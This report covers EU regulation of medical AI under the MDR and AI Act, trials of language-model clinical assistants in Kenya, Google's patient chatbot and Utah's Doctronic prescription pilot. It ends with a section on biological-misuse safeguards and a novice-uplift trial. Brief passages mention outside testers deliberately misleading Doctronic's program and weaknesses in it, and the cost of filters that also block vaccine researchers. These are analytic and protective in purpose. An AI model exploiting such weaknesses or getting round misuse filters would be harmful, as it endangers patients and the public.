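The US FDA reviews medical AI under a single device law, but a company that sells it in the European Union has to satisfy two. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which began to apply in May 2021, covers medical devices of every kind. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers AI in every industry. In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for medical devices by a year, to August 2028. Manufacturers complain that the two laws make them do much of the same work twice and keep useful products from patients. Some of the lost time goes to tests that may protect patients, but some of it has little to do with safety.

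### What each law requires

The MDR sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Makers of most Class I devices certify their own products. Makers of devices in the higher classes must submit their evidence to a notified body, an independent organisation that governments designate to examine it. If the evidence is good enough, the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. The maker must supply clinical evidence, manage the device's risks, keep technical files and monitor the device after release.

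Software once faced much lighter rules. Servy, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges* that medical AI was in a regulatory "grey area" when they began researching it in 2016. Under the MDR's Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment now usually falls into Class IIa or higher. *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare* reports that about 75 per cent of commercial AI devices relate to radiology, and that all but one of these are in Class IIa or above.

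A device that a notified body must assess also counts as high-risk under the AI Act if the AI is the device itself or one of its safety components. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) sets out the resulting duties, and the table compares the main ones with those of the MDR.

| Subject | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clinical evidence from patients like those the device is for | Training, validation and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible |
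| Risk management | Risks to patients' health and safety | The same, plus risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Technical files and quality system | Yes | Yes, with added contents on AI |
| Human oversight | No separate duty for AI | Clinicians can understand, question and override the output |
| Records | Traceability of devices | Logs of how the AI system operates |
| After release | Monitoring of safety and performance | Monitoring of the AI system |

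The two laws overlap most in risk management, technical files, quality systems and monitoring. The AI Act adds most in its requirements for the data used to build a model. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, give the example of a program that misses skin cancer in patients with darker skin because its training data included too few of them. A good clinical evaluation under the MDR could reveal that fault if the test patients were varied enough, but checking the training data could reveal the cause before any patient was involved.

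Makers do not have to run the same accuracy study twice. Under the European Commission's official guidance on how the two laws fit together, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), they can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system, technical files and conformity assessment, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains. They still have to show that they meet every requirement of both laws, which use different terms. The MDR's "manufacturer" is called a "provider" in the AI Act. The MDR's "user" is a person, such as a radiologist, while the AI Act's "deployer" can be a whole hospital. Most of the duplicated work is therefore matching one set of requirements to the other and documenting the result.

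*AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation* argues that neither of the two laws deals adequately with the risks to patients in many uses of AI for treatment and nursing.

### The APPRISE project

APPRISE was a planned trial of a program that would schedule rheumatology appointments according to how patients walked. People with inflammatory arthritis have flares, periods when their disease gets worse, and these often come between routine visits. In a pilot study called ActConnect, researchers gave activity trackers to 174 patients and trained a model on their minute-by-minute step counts. The model distinguished weeks when patients reported a flare from other weeks with sensitivity and specificity above 94 per cent.

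The researchers then planned a one-year international randomised trial with 800 patients, and won a grant from FOREUM, a foundation for rheumatology research. All the patients would wear a tracker. The intervention group would first report their flares every week so that the researchers could calibrate the algorithm. After that, they would have follow-up visits when the algorithm detected a flare. The control group would receive usual care.

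Errors in such a program affect patients, so regulators had reason to look at it before the trial. Suppose patients have a flare in 10 per cent of weeks and the model performs as it did in the pilot. Over 1,000 patient-weeks, it would detect 94 flares, miss 6 and raise 54 false alarms. Each false alarm could take up an appointment, and a patient with a missed flare might wait longer for treatment.

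The MDR allows researchers to test software that has no CE mark. But according to Servy and colleagues, authorisation for a large trial required data, traceability records and risk-management documents close to what APPRISE would have needed for the CE mark itself. They blame the MDR's higher risk classes for software, combined with the AI Act's high-risk label. The nature of software probably contributed too, because much of a program's technical file describes its data, design and possible failures, which researchers can document before any trial. The final application then mainly adds the trial's results.

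Putting this work before the trial makes failed projects more expensive. In a hypothetical example, the paperwork for a modest trial costs €100,000, full certification paperwork costs another €400,000, and one project in four succeeds. If teams complete the full paperwork only after a successful trial, four projects cost €800,000 in total. If they must complete nearly all of it before the trial, the total is about €2 million. A large manufacturer can spread the cost of failed projects over many products, but a hospital research group on a single grant cannot.

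The researchers cancelled APPRISE, citing both technical difficulties and regulation. They don't describe the technical difficulties or estimate how much each factor contributed. At least one technical task was substantial, since the team planned to redevelop the original algorithm from the pilot's data because it was not publicly available. The people reporting the case come from the field that lost the project and use it to argue for simpler rules, and they don't include a regulator's account.

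The AI Act's part in the decision is also uncertain. When Servy and colleagues published their account in March 2026, the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were not due to apply until August 2027, and the Act largely exempts research before a product goes on sale. The MDR therefore probably required most of the documents that APPRISE had to produce by law. The AI Act may have mattered more as a future expense, because a successful program would have had to comply with it before reaching patients.

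The cancellation prevented the program's first use outside research and, perhaps more importantly, kept anyone from finding out whether the program helped.

### Forecasts by industry, and a before-and-after study

COCIR, a trade body for makers of medical imaging equipment and health software, wrote *Impact of proposed AIA on patients, clinicians, and medical device industry* while the AI Act was still a proposal. It forecast that European patients would get AI devices three times later than Americans, that conformity assessments would take three times as long as in the US, and that compliance costs would rise by 30 to 40 per cent.

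COCIR gave no data, method or source for any of these figures. Its members would pay the costs, and it was campaigning for the EU to handle AI requirements through device law. The forecasts are also hard to interpret because COCIR did not say how long European assessments took before the AI Act. Three times the FDA's recent median of five months for a 510(k) would be 15 months. If European assessments already took 12 months, the Act would account for only 3 months of the 10-month difference from the FDA. Nobody can check the forecasts properly until the duties apply.

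Another trade body, MedTech Europe, estimates that AI could save roughly 400,000 lives, €200 billion and 1.8 billion working hours in European healthcare each year, according to *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*. Savings that large would be a strong reason to move quickly if the products worked. But the estimate covers AI in general, and patients would have lost little if a program like Epic's first sepsis model had been delayed.

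Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked for the Act's effects by comparing data from before and after its announcement. They used six years of records from the FDA, the Health AI Register, the patent database WIPO Patentscope and the OECD Policy Observatory. They measured market access by the number of approved AI devices and the pace of innovation by new patent filings. They also looked at venture capital for young and small companies.

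The study found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals or patents. Average funding did differ between EU and non-EU countries, but this comparison was only descriptive, and Europe may have had less venture capital for reasons unrelated to the Act.

The results are evidence against the claim that the prospect of the AI Act quickly drove medical AI out of Europe. Il Sole 24 Ore contrasts them with a warning from Northwestern University that strict requirements could prompt European start-ups to move their research abroad. Both could be right, because no maker of medical devices has yet had to meet the Act's high-risk duties, pay for an assessment under them or withdraw a product for breaching them.

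Patents are also a slow measure. A company files one after months or years of research, and the application usually becomes public about 18 months later. Device approvals can reflect even earlier company decisions. If a company abandoned a project because of the announcement, the effect might therefore not appear in the data for several years.

The date is also a problem because the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the same year the MDR began to apply. If the proposal counts as the announcement, a fall in European approvals could have come from either law, and growing interest in AI could have hidden a fall caused by both. A finding of no significant change also doesn't rule out a moderate effect, especially when the numbers vary a lot from year to year.

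### Why the EU postponed the AI Act's duties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the high-risk duties move from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in medical devices, and from August 2026 to December 2027 for separately listed high-risk uses. Khan and Saeed's example of a listed use is software that assesses emergency calls or decides which ones get help first.

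The case for postponement is that companies could not prepare properly. European standards bodies were late writing the technical standards that set out how to comply, and national governments were late setting up the assessment system. In the amending law, the EU accepts that these delays made compliance a heavier burden than expected. This partly supports the industry's complaint, but it attributes the extra burden to the delays rather than to the safety requirements themselves.

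Postponement also means another year without the Act's specific duties on training data, human oversight and logs. The MDR still applies, so the devices are still reviewed. How much protection patients lose depends on how many faults the AI Act would catch that the MDR misses, which no one has yet had the chance to count.

ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee of European Doctors opposed proposals to make patient data easier to use for training AI, fearing that weaker privacy rules would damage patients' trust. But privacy can conflict with accuracy. A hospital needs records of patients' ethnicity, for example, to check whether a program misses more cancers in one ethnic group. The Omnibus lets more organisations process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

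The Omnibus also partly addresses duplication by letting the Commission limit an AI Act requirement where device law already provides equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Until it does, makers won't know which duties they can drop, and they will then have a year to adjust.

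Industry associations had asked the EU to go further and move the MDR from Section A of the AI Act's first annex to Section B. The AI Act's duties apply directly to products under Section A laws, but for products under Section B laws, they take effect later, through each industry's own law. The European Parliament had backed the move, but the final compromise left the MDR in Section A.

### The proposed reform of device law

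In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the MDR too. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, analyse the plan as it stood in August 2026. One of them works for the device maker Philips, but they criticise the proposal as too loose in some places and too narrow in others. They think it will probably be adopted in 2027 or 2028, after further amendments.

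The reform would make Class I the default for medical software, which would spare low-risk programs an outside assessment. Freyer and colleagues doubt that many would benefit. The proposed wording would put software that informs care in a serious situation in Class IIa, along with software for many less serious situations. The boundary between the classes remains vague, and mistakes would matter more than they do now, because a maker that wrongly chose Class I would avoid the notified body altogether. The proposal includes a procedure for settling disputes over a device's class, but it can only help if someone notices the mistake.

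Makers would also have more freedom in choosing evidence. The definition of clinical data would expand to include published studies that were not peer reviewed, and makers could more often rely on non-clinical evidence such as computer simulation. Randomised trials may be impractical for some kinds of AI, so the change could bring useful products to patients sooner. Freyer and colleagues question whether the evidence would be strong enough for higher-risk devices. American experience with CAD supports their concern, because the software marked many cancers in laboratory studies but did not make radiologists more accurate in practice.

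For highly innovative devices, the Commission proposes expert advice and priority review, in which notified bodies would examine evidence as it arrives. This could allow a diagnostic device for a disease that has no good test to reach patients earlier. But if the number of assessors stays the same, giving some makers priority will make others wait longer.

At present, a hospital can build and use its own device without a notified body if no equivalent is on sale, but it cannot transfer the device to another institution. Kiwa's *AIB 2025-1 MDCG 2025-6* confirms that such in-house devices also do not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The reform would let hospitals share them when this serves patients' health, and would let a hospital keep using one for ten years after a commercial equivalent appeared. This would help academic centres that have good tools but do not want to become manufacturers,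 and might give small hospitals access to those tools.

Freyer and colleagues think this exemption could be abused. Every medical device is supposed to serve patients' health, so requiring that excludes almost nothing, and a developer can make software differ from a commercial rival by adding a minor feature. A company could also supply a program that hospitals put into service under their own responsibility, and it would reach patients without the assessment its competitors had to pay for. A draft report in the European Parliament would remove the duty to publish a declaration about such devices, which would make abuse harder for outsiders to notice.

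The reform would also add predetermined change control plans, like those in the United States, to the MDR. Freyer and colleagues welcome them but point out that nobody can plan for changes in a system that keeps learning from new patients.

### Which delays protect patients

These delays differ in what patients would lose without them. Without the clinical study, they would lose evidence about whether a device works. APPRISE needed a year of follow-up because the researchers wanted to observe a year of flares and appointments, and paperwork reform could not have shortened it much. The MDR's clinical evidence requirement is the part of European law most likely to delay first use for a good reason.

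By contrast, if a maker has already shown a notified body that its training data include enough older women, describing the same data again in another law's terms protects nobody. This duplication takes staff time and could delay an application when the same few people have to write both sets of documents. The number of months it adds is unknown. COCIR's figure of 30 to 40 per cent covers the whole cost of the Act, which would include new safety work as well as duplication.

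Time spent waiting for an assessor produces no evidence either. Freyer and colleagues describe notified bodies as short of capacity, and the AI Act will give them more to examine. To ease the shortage, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess medical devices assess high-risk AI for 18 months from July 2026, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. Bodies not designated under the AI Act by then may be unable to do this work just as demand rises. The Omnibus also simplifies the application for designation, which would reduce delay without removing any test.

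Uncertainty about the rules can keep a product off the market before they apply. ICT&health reports that OpenEvidence, an AI program that answers doctors' clinical questions, became unavailable in Europe in April 2026 because, the company said, it could not realistically meet the AI Act's high-risk obligations. Those obligations were at least four months away, even on the original timetable. The same article describes healthcare providers postponing software that writes up consultations, although some of it could count as low-risk. Legislators have added to the uncertainty by repeatedly changing the rules. A company planning a device today must guess what the Commission will decide about duplicate duties by August 2027, and whether a new MDR will follow.

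Some delays have causes other than the two laws' safety tests. Servy and colleagues mention that EuCanImage, a project to build a European platform of cancer images, lost time over data-sharing procedures and ethical approvals in different countries. In a group of projects called AI for Health Imaging, centres anonymised their data in different ways and had to agree on a common method. These obstacles existed before the MDR, although the researchers think stricter reviews have made them worse.

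APPRISE does not fit any one of these categories. Its researchers did not report a long wait for an assessor, and the AI Act's duties had not begun, so duplication can't have been the main legal obstacle. They needed a way to test a promising program under supervision before doing almost all the work required to sell it. The proposed MDR reform includes regulatory sandboxes, in which makers and authorities agree on a time-limited test and its conditions. But Freyer and colleagues find that the rules for clinical investigations would still restrict testing on patients in a sandbox, and that the new definition of clinical data excludes evidence produced there.

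## Language-model assistants in clinics

The APPRISE team could not run a large trial of its program without first doing most of the work needed to sell it. Three projects using large language models, which are AI systems that produce text, found easier ways to start. Kenya's device regulator decided that a program for checking clinicians' work was outside its authority, so a chain of clinics could try it with approval from an ethics committee and the health authorities. Google tested a chatbot for patients as a registered research study. Utah suspended some of its rules so that a company's software could renew prescriptions. Safety in these projects depended largely on what the developers built in and what their overseers asked for.

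### One visit with AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice but is not a doctor. In February 2024 Penda gave its clinical officers an assistant that commented on a case when they clicked a button. Staff reviewed 100 of its answers and found none unsafe, but clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda therefore rebuilt it to run in the background of every visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

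Suppose a mother brings in a three-year-old with a cough and a runny nose.

1. The clinical officer types in the complaint and the child's vital signs. When she moves to the next field, the record system sends GPT-4o everything she has written so far, without the child's name. It also sends instructions that summarise clinical guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. If she forgot to take the child's temperature, a red alert appears.
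2. She adds the history and her examination. The answer comes back within about three seconds. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell means it has advice that she can open or ignore.
3. She diagnoses a viral infection and gets another green tick.
4. She prescribes an antibiotic, which does nothing against a virus. A red window opens with the reason for concern and a suggested action, and she has to acknowledge it before she can continue.
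5. She can keep the prescription or remove it. If she removes it, the model checks the plan again. If she keeps it, Penda counts the visit as "left in red".

Penda chose these moments after trying others. In early tests, the model checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Penda also made the model more lenient about incomplete histories, because constant alerts would have taught clinicians to ignore it. Even so, at the start of the study, 45 per cent of visits had at least one part that the model rated red on its first check.

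Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and says she would otherwise have sent the child home. Two studies have tried to measure how often the program makes a difference.

### The first study, before and after coaching

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the published totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, including 29 from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the program.

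After a settling-in period in February, Penda began coaching its staff in March. Respected colleagues showed clinicians how to use the alerts, and Penda told each clinician how many of their visits they had left in red and how they ranked against others. The first two columns of figures in the table are calculated from the published reductions and the numbers of errors avoided.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Reduction before coaching | Reduction after coaching |
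|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 6% (may be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 4% (may be chance) | 13% |

The error rates are high partly because the raters counted any clinically meaningful shortcoming, such as missing advice about follow-up. At first, clinicians with AI Consult left 35 to 40 per cent of visits in red, about the same as the other group would have. After coaching, they left about 20 per cent in red, while the other group stayed at about 40. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because in February Penda also fixed a fault that had made the alerts too slow to be useful.

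The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the fall in errors could reflect fuller notes about the same care. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group had a median of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, though random disagreement is more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

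Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients did not answer.

Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the other group. If that 3.4-minute difference is typical, clinicians spent about 45 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided. That may be worthwhile if the error would have harmed someone, but it may not be if the clinic was crowded and the error was a missing line about follow-up.

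Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the reviewers found no case in which the program's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have AI Consult. The program was running silently on that clinician's visits and had produced several red alerts that nobody saw. The other was an infant in the AI group with low oxygen levels. The program recommended oxygen, but early in the study the software did not display red alerts reliably. Nobody knows whether either clinician would have acted on the program's warnings. Running the program silently gave Penda a fair comparison, but it also withheld warnings that might have helped.

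OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there. The company also has an interest in the result, because it argues that health care has been slow to use what its models can do. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, but it was a good reason to want a second study.

### The randomised trial of patients' health

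Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began the second study on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended, and published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the program but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

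The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the control group.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate reversed direction, to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. But the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial did not show a benefit. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, and its results make an effect that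 large unlikely.

Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, a panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to judge diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when clinicians had the tool than when they didn't. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716.

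Several things might explain why better notes did not lead to fewer failures. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. The trial also added no incentives to follow the alerts, and in the first study the program had little clear effect on diagnosis and treatment until coaching began. About half of the control group had probably used AI Consult during the first study. If they learned from its alerts, as Korom and colleagues believe clinicians did, their patients may have benefited too.

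The delay was much smaller than in the first study, with a median consultation of 11 minutes in both groups. GPT-4o cost about four US cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

In the paper's summary, the researchers call the assistance safe, but in the discussion they warn that finding no difference in harm does not establish that care with AI Consult is as safe as care without it. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or were hospitalized. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided against extending the trial.

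After the first study but before these results, Korom told TIME that Penda would probably not want its clinicians to work entirely without the program.

### A chatbot that prepares patients for appointments

Between November 2025 and May 2026, researchers at Google ran a trial comparing two chatbots for patients, reported in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They recruited adults through the Google Health app and analysed 866 conversations. Both chatbots used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control chatbot had brief instructions to answer health questions without giving a diagnosis or medical advice, and to keep a summary for the visit. The preparation chatbot also asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor.

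Three primary care doctors rated 272 completed conversations, with one doctor rating each. They did not know how the study worked or which chatbot they were reading. A conversation counted as highly reliable if the doctor gave every step at least four out of five for both safety and appropriateness. It counted as highly useful if the doctor gave similarly high marks for completeness and fit with the patient. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

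| Doctors' verdict | Control chatbot | Preparation chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable and highly useful | 42 (50.6%) | 122 (64.6%) |
| Highly reliable only | 32 (38.6%) | 45 (23.8%) |
| Highly useful only | 0 | 5 (2.6%) |
| Neither | 9 (10.8%) | 17 (9.0%) |
| All conversations rated | 83 | 189 |

Adding the first two rows shows that 89.2 per cent of control conversations and 88.4 per cent of preparation conversations were highly reliable. Tan and colleagues conclude that the preparation chatbot was more useful and no less safe. The gain in usefulness is fairly convincing, but the evidence on safety is weaker than the similar percentages suggest.

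The study included so few conversations that the preparation chatbot's true rate of reliable conversations could plausibly be anywhere from nine percentage points lower than the control's to seven points higher. The MASAI researchers decided beforehand how large an increase in interval cancers they needed to rule out, but Tan and colleagues set no such limit for reliability. Their failure to find a difference therefore can't show that the two chatbots are equally safe.

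The third row of the table may matter more than the totals, because a patient is more likely to act on a thorough, personal answer, so a mistake in one could do more harm than the same mistake in a vague answer. The preparation chatbot had five conversations in that row and the control had none. But this difference could be chance too, because if the control chatbot's true rate were also 2.6 per cent, 83 conversations would contain none about one time in nine.

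The ratings also do not distinguish a slightly careless answer from a dangerous one if both score below four. The doctors could read only the conversation, so if a patient forgot to mention a blood-thinning drug, an answer could look sensible to the doctor and still be wrong for that patient. The doctors did not rate any of the conversations that patients abandoned, which were about 42 per cent of the total.

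Patients were more positive about the preparation chatbot. In a survey after the conversation, 73.8 per cent of its users felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0 per cent in the control group. Patients' opinions did not correlate with the doctors' ratings, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the chatbot's answers were reliable. Only 59 respondents to a later survey had seen a clinician by then, too few to show whether the preparation improved their appointments. The trial also had no group that prepared without a chatbot, for example with a printed list of questions.

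### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

AI Consult and Google's chatbot leave medical decisions to a clinician, but Utah is testing whether software can make one kind of decision largely by itself. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can try an AI product. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, and announced the pilot in January 2026.

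A patient who is running out of a long-term medicine can ask Doctronic's program for a renewal, which costs $4 according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The program tells the patient that it is an AI and explains how to complain to the state. It verifies the existing prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the treatment still works. It then approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or passes the case to a doctor.

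The program can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it can renew 191 common medicines, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. Medical Economics (2026) adds that the pilot excludes drugs that need regular laboratory tests. The program must refer a case to a doctor if there are worrying symptoms, a possible drug interaction, conflicting information or unusual complexity. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

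The pilot is a staged rollout, which the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes in three phases:

- In the first phase, a doctor reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In the second, the program sends the renewal itself and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards.
- In the third, doctors review only a random sample.

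In the terms of the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, the software would move from acting under supervision to acting almost alone.

Dinsmore reports that doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10 per cent after that. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, they could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 1.2 per cent. A program that made a serious error once in 1,000 renewals would still have a 78 per cent chance of making none in the first 250. Doctors who see the program's recommendation first may also accept it too readily, much as some radiologists seem to have relied on CAD. Asking doctors to decide before they see the recommendation would better measure how often they agree with the program.

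Doctronic claims that its system agrees with doctors' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). That figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the program's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81 per cent of cases. It has limited relevance to prescription renewals, where the main danger is failing to notice that something about the patient has changed.

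### Liability and the medical board's objections

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state promises not to punish Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as it keeps to the agreement, and not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the program handled. But patients can still sue Doctronic, and the company must cover claims against the two state agencies, so it still has a financial reason to avoid injuries. Rogers used the same incentive to explain why some devices seemed to become safer after the FDA stopped reviewing them. A patient given a drug that interacts badly with another may also find it easier to trace the harm than a woman whose cancer a mammography program missed.

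On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. They feared it would authorise renewals without proper clinical oversight, and warned against letting financial motives override patient safety. The state refused the next day, replying that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It invited the board, which has only an advisory role, to review the data.

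That answers the objection for the first phase, but the board's concern applies mainly to the later phases. The state could address it by publishing, before the second phase begins, how often the program may disagree with doctors and how serious the disagreements may be.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require that the program have access to each patient's existing health record. A record could reveal a recent diagnosis that the patient forgot to mention. But the memorandum notes that renewals across the US health system routinely happen with limited information. A stricter requirement could exclude patients whose records are hard to obtain.

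About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot was still in its first phase. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors on a published scale, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the program had found weaknesses, though the office thought these unlikely to harm ordinary users. It is unclear whether the pilot has since reached the second phase. The initial 12-month agreement ends in late October 2026, and Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 months.

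### What the safety features cost

| | AI Consult | Google's preparation chatbot | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety features | A clinician decides; serious alerts interrupt | No diagnosis; a doctor sees the patient afterwards | Limited list of drugs; doctors approve every renewal at first |
| Cost in time | 3.4 minutes a visit in the first study, little in the trial | A longer conversation for the patient, at most | A doctor's review of each renewal; months before the program may act alone |
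| Evidence so far | Better notes, but no proven effect on patients' health | Patients feel better prepared; reliability ratings are similar but imprecise | No serious incidents reported early on; no robust evidence of benefit |

All three developers included safety features from the start, but Penda's did not all work at first. Clinicians used its earlier assistant too little, and the red alerts in its new one were slow and sometimes invisible in the first weeks. Penda found these problems by watching clinicians at work, which it could not do in its tests before release. A longer silent run might have shown that the alerts were slow, but not whether clinicians would notice them or act on them.

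Keeping a human in charge let Penda and Google reach first use quickly. It also limited what their studies could show, because an assistant can help a patient only if somebody acts on its advice. In Utah, the first phase delays the benefit the state wants to measure, because doctors save little work while they approve every renewal. The state has scheduled most of its measurements of benefit for later phases.

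The wait could be long for less common medicines. If patients request 50 renewals a week in one class of drug, doctors will have checked 250 in five weeks. At two a week, they will need almost two and a half years, which is longer than the agreement can last even with an extension. A smaller first sample for low-risk drugs would shorten the wait but make a rare error easier to miss.

Updates are simplest for Penda, which designed AI Consult to let it replace GPT-4o with another model. Stronger models were already available when the first study appeared. No device regulator would need to approve the change. However, the trial's findings apply to GPT-4o, and a new model could make different mistakes. Penda could run the new model silently alongside the old one for a few weeks and have doctors compare the alerts, as the hospitals in the 2026 Epic study compared two versions of Epic's sepsis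 model. At more than 1,000 visits a day, even a short run would reveal most common faults.

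## Safeguards against biological misuse in AI models used for research

The assistants in Kenya and Utah could harm patients by giving wrong answers. AI models that help biologists with research carry a further risk, because a correct answer could help someone make a biological weapon, and medical researchers often need the same answer. In the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says that the information behind a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine". The AI company Anthropic gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop the blood pressure drug captopril.

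To prevent biological misuse, developers remove hazardous material from a model's training data, add filters that refuse certain requests, and reserve some abilities for users they have vetted. These limits can stop a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker. Testing a sepsis alarm can save time later by preventing repairs, but these limits mostly can't save time, so they have to be justified by the harm they prevent.

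### How much the models help a novice

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public randomised trial of this question. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, which were harmless stand-ins for the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

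Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance. The models may have helped with individual steps. In cell culture, an ordinary skill in medical research, 68.8 per cent succeeded with the models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Because so few people had finished the sequence, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

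Because the completion rate was low, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence. A very large benefit to novices is unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

Hong and colleagues used the models without their safety filters, so the trial measured how much the models could help novices, not how well the filters work. The results suggest that strict filters on those models would have prevented little misuse by novices and would also have deprived beginners in legitimate laboratories of little help.

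The trial used models from mid-2025, however, and developers describe newer ones very differently. Anthropic says that Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities the user could not find anywhere else. Anthropic is also worried about skilled groups and state weapons programmes. The trial provides little evidence about these users, who may already have the practical experience that Hong's novices lacked.

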